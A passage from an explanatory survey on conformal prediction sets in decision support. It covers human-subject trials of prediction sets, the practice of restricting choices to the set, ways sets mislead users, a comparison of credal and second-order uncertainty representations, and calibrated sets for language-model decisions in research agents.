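For {husky, malamute} and α = 0.05, this is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95 for the strong drug and 4 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.05 for the mild one, so the same set now leads to the mild drug. The argument assumes coverage of 1 − α at every input, which the practical version of the method cannot guarantee. In tests that included medical diagnosis, the method still made fewer critical mistakes than choosing by the worst case inside the set, particularly when errors outside the set were severe.

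### Experiments with people

These rules assume a person who knows the cost of every outcome and calculates correctly. There was little early evidence on how real people use prediction sets. In 2022, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller found that people trusted sets more than single predictions, but the study had only 15 participants per group, too few to show much about accuracy.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants had to identify everyday objects shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels and 50 saw a conformal set made with the RAPS score. The lists and the sets had about the same coverage, which participants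 were told.

The table gives effect sizes, which are differences in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between participants.

| Task | Labels to choose from | Average conformal set | Conformal set vs no help | Conformal set vs three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The sets clearly saved time only on the names task.

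The conformal sets were shorter than the lists and also varied in size, so the trial can't show which difference helped. A follow-up suggests that length matters. With a less efficient version of RAPS on the emotions task, the average set grew to 2.77 labels and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate with both versions when the sets were the same size, but the less efficient version produced fewer single-label sets, on which people were most accurate.

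On the emotions task, the model's top label was correct 67.2% of the time, and people given conformal sets did eight points worse. They also did worse than the model on the names task. The objects task was the only one where people given sets beat both the model and people without help.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with other forms of model advice in a study of 600 people. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the participants had no help, a quarter saw the model's top label with its probability, a quarter saw the top ten labels with their probabilities, and a quarter saw a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%, which listed labels in order of confidence but without probabilities.

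Some photographs were ordinary and others had heavy blur, frost or snow added. The table shows estimated accuracy for four groups of photographs.

| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, corrupted | about 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, ordinary, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Hard, corrupted, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
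| Hard, corrupted, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Across all photographs, people were 66% accurate with prediction sets, 64% with ten labels, 63% with one label and 41% without help. Sets helped most where the model's top labels were often wrong, and they reduced accuracy on corrupted images that were easy to label.

Prediction sets had an advantage on hard corrupted images because they contained the true label for 90% of them, while the top ten labels contained it for 60% of the images with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger ones. Corruption breaks exchangeability, so this coverage was not guaranteed. People without help were right 52% of the time on the images with the largest sets, and a list of 91 labels did not improve on that. Even on ordinary photographs, the set contained the correct label in 60% of the cases where people using sets answered wrongly.

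Giving every group equal coverage can widen the gap in how much prediction sets help, because groups that are harder for the model to classify need longer sets than easy ones, and longer sets are less useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports further trials that measured how much sets improved people's accuracy on different groups of examples. The improvement was uneven, and calibrating each group separately made it more so. The paper recommends equalising set sizes instead, which was associated with smaller gaps in the trials. This would leave the harder groups with lower coverage, which matters if users rely on the set to rule labels out.

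### Making people choose from the set

Participants in these trials could ignore the set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) says that such systems usually aim for a person and a model together to outperform either alone, and that studies relying on people to judge when to trust a model had been inconclusive. An alternative is to make people choose from the set. In 2023, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez found that people were more accurate under this restriction than when they could pick any of 16 labels.

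Requiring an expert to choose from a prediction set can also cause errors. Suppose the sets omit the true breed for 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs, and the expert would have identified 40 of those 100 correctly without the sets. The requirement then causes 40 errors, although it may prevent more than 40 on other photographs by removing tempting wrong answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses conformal risk control to keep the average rate of such errors below a limit that the user chooses. Tests on human predictions from two studies showed a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

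*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to sequences of decisions. In this larger experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing wildfires. An AI agent scored every possible action, and the system allowed only those whose scores were close enough to the best. People with this system did about 30% better than people playing alone and more than 2% better than the agent.

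These action sets were not conformal and had no coverage guarantee. The researchers instead tuned how close a score had to be by trying different values and measuring people's results in the game. The experiment supports narrowing people's choices, but suggests that the best amount of narrowing may have little to do with a coverage target picked in advance.

### How a set can mislead

A prediction set doesn't specify how to divide belief among its labels. Hullman and colleagues describe several strategies people might use, some of which lead to poor decisions. One is to treat every label in the set as equally likely and ignore the rest. Given {husky, malamute}, the vet would give each breed a 50% chance and rule out a collie. The vet would then calculate the strong drug's expected loss as 0.5, when it is actually 4.30.

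Another strategy combines the set with what the user already believes. Suppose half of a vet's patients are huskies, a third are malamutes and a sixth are collies. For a photograph of a new dog, the set is {malamute, collie} and the target coverage is 95%. The vet might divide the 95% between the two breeds in their usual ratio of two to one, which gives the malamute 63% and the collie 32%, and assign the remaining 5% to the husky. But the 95% doesn't apply to this particular set. The two-to-one ratio also leaves out anything the photograph shows about which of the two breeds is more likely.

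A vet with enough past cases could count how often each breed was correct when this exact set appeared. But ten breeds allow 1,024 different sets, so most would appear too rarely for this to work. Hullman and colleagues point out that someone who already knows the correct probabilities for each photograph gains nothing from a set. Sets can therefore help only people who don't fully know how the inputs relate to the outcomes.

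In interviews from 2022, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment dangerous. Marginal coverage gives little protection for this use, so the sets would need calibration by class. Some applied papers misleadingly describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

Doctors may also have information that the model doesn't, such as what a patient said during the appointment. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can then differ from the ones the doctor should use, because they leave this information out. A doctor who must choose from the set can't act on the information if it suggests a condition outside the set.

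### Credal sets or distributions over distributions

Some decisions do not require a person to interpret a set. For example, a program can use a measure of ignorance to decide which images to send to an expert. It can represent ignorance with a credal set or a second-order distribution. Comparisons between the two are often unfair because each is usually produced by a different model.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built a second-order distribution and a credal set from the same predicted label distributions. An ensemble or an approximate Bayesian network produced four to ten of these for each image. The second-order distribution gave each one equal weight. The credal set contained every distribution whose probability for each class was between the lowest and highest predicted for that class.

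The credal set keeps only the lowest and highest probabilities. Suppose five forecasts put the probability of a husky at 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%. The credal set runs from 50% to 90%, as it would for forecasts of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The second-order distribution distinguishes these cases. The average distance from the median forecast is 8 percentage points in the first and 12 in the second.

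The researchers computed three measures of ignorance for each representation, using six kinds of model with ten training runs each. They used these measures to decline the most uncertain images and to detect images from unfamiliar sources. The detection score is the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. The table gives averages over the six kinds of model, multiplied by 100. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images were house numbers and clothing. For a collection of ship photographs, they were ships from other collections and corrupted photographs.

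| Measure | Declining, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing | Other ships | Corrupted ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution: mutual information | 98.1 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 82.5 |
| Distribution: variance | 98.2 | 76.9 | 84.7 | 86.6 | 83.0 |
| Distribution: Wasserstein distance | 98.2 | 81.7 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 85.1 |
| Credal set: entropy difference | 97.6 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Credal set: largest probability gap | 98.2 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 84.6 |
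| Credal set: Hartley measure | 98.2 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 85.6 |

Neither representation was better with every measure. The Hartley measure had the highest average in all four detection tests, while Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the forecasts lie from a central one, did slightly better at declining images. On house numbers, the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. The best and worst measures of the same representation were about five points apart, while the best measures of the two representations were 1.3 points apart.

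The methods performed about the same when they could reject images. They all used the same underlying model, which was already accurate, so rejecting somewhat different images changed the results little. The differences were similarly small on medical images of tissue from five Dutch hospitals.

The entropy difference did badly in most tests. With two breeds, it is the same whether the probability of husky ranges from 50% to 100% or from 0% to 100%, because both credal sets include an even split and complete certainty. The Hartley measure avoids this problem but is impractical with many classes. The results apply only to credal sets made from the range of an ensemble's forecasts. The comparison did not include random sets or conformal credal sets.

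### A language model choosing among options

*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applies conformal sets to a model that makes decisions for AI agents doing scientific research. The benchmark has ten types of decision, including which direction to take and whether to ask the user for confirmation. The model assigns a probability to each candidate answer. Split conformal prediction, calibrated separately for each type of decision, then turns these probabilities into a set with a target coverage of 95%.

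The study compared a version of the model that uses the current state of the project with one that uses only the question. The version that uses the project state returned smaller sets on average for all ten types, with similar overall coverage. This fits the earlier finding that informative features reduce average set size.

Coverage is harder to judge for a single type of decision, because the tests used only 50 cases per type. If true coverage is 95%, measured coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points for one type and about 1 point for all 500 cases together. An agent might act when its set contains one answer and consult the user otherwise, but the 95% target doesn't apply separately to the one-answer sets.

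Conformal calibration is attractive here because a language model's own probabilities can be extreme. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), Qwen3-14B gave one class a probability close to 1 and the others close to 0 when predicting review scores. The paper builds conformal sets with the score 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for a class, and picks the output whose worst case over the set is best, as Kiyani and colleagues recommend.

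However, calibration can't correct the model's ranking. If the model is confidently wrong in a fifth of the calibration cases and the target is 90%, the threshold falls among scores close to 1. The sets then include classes to which the model gave almost no probability, and worst-case choices based on these sets will be very cautious. The paper also warns that its data may not be exchangeable.
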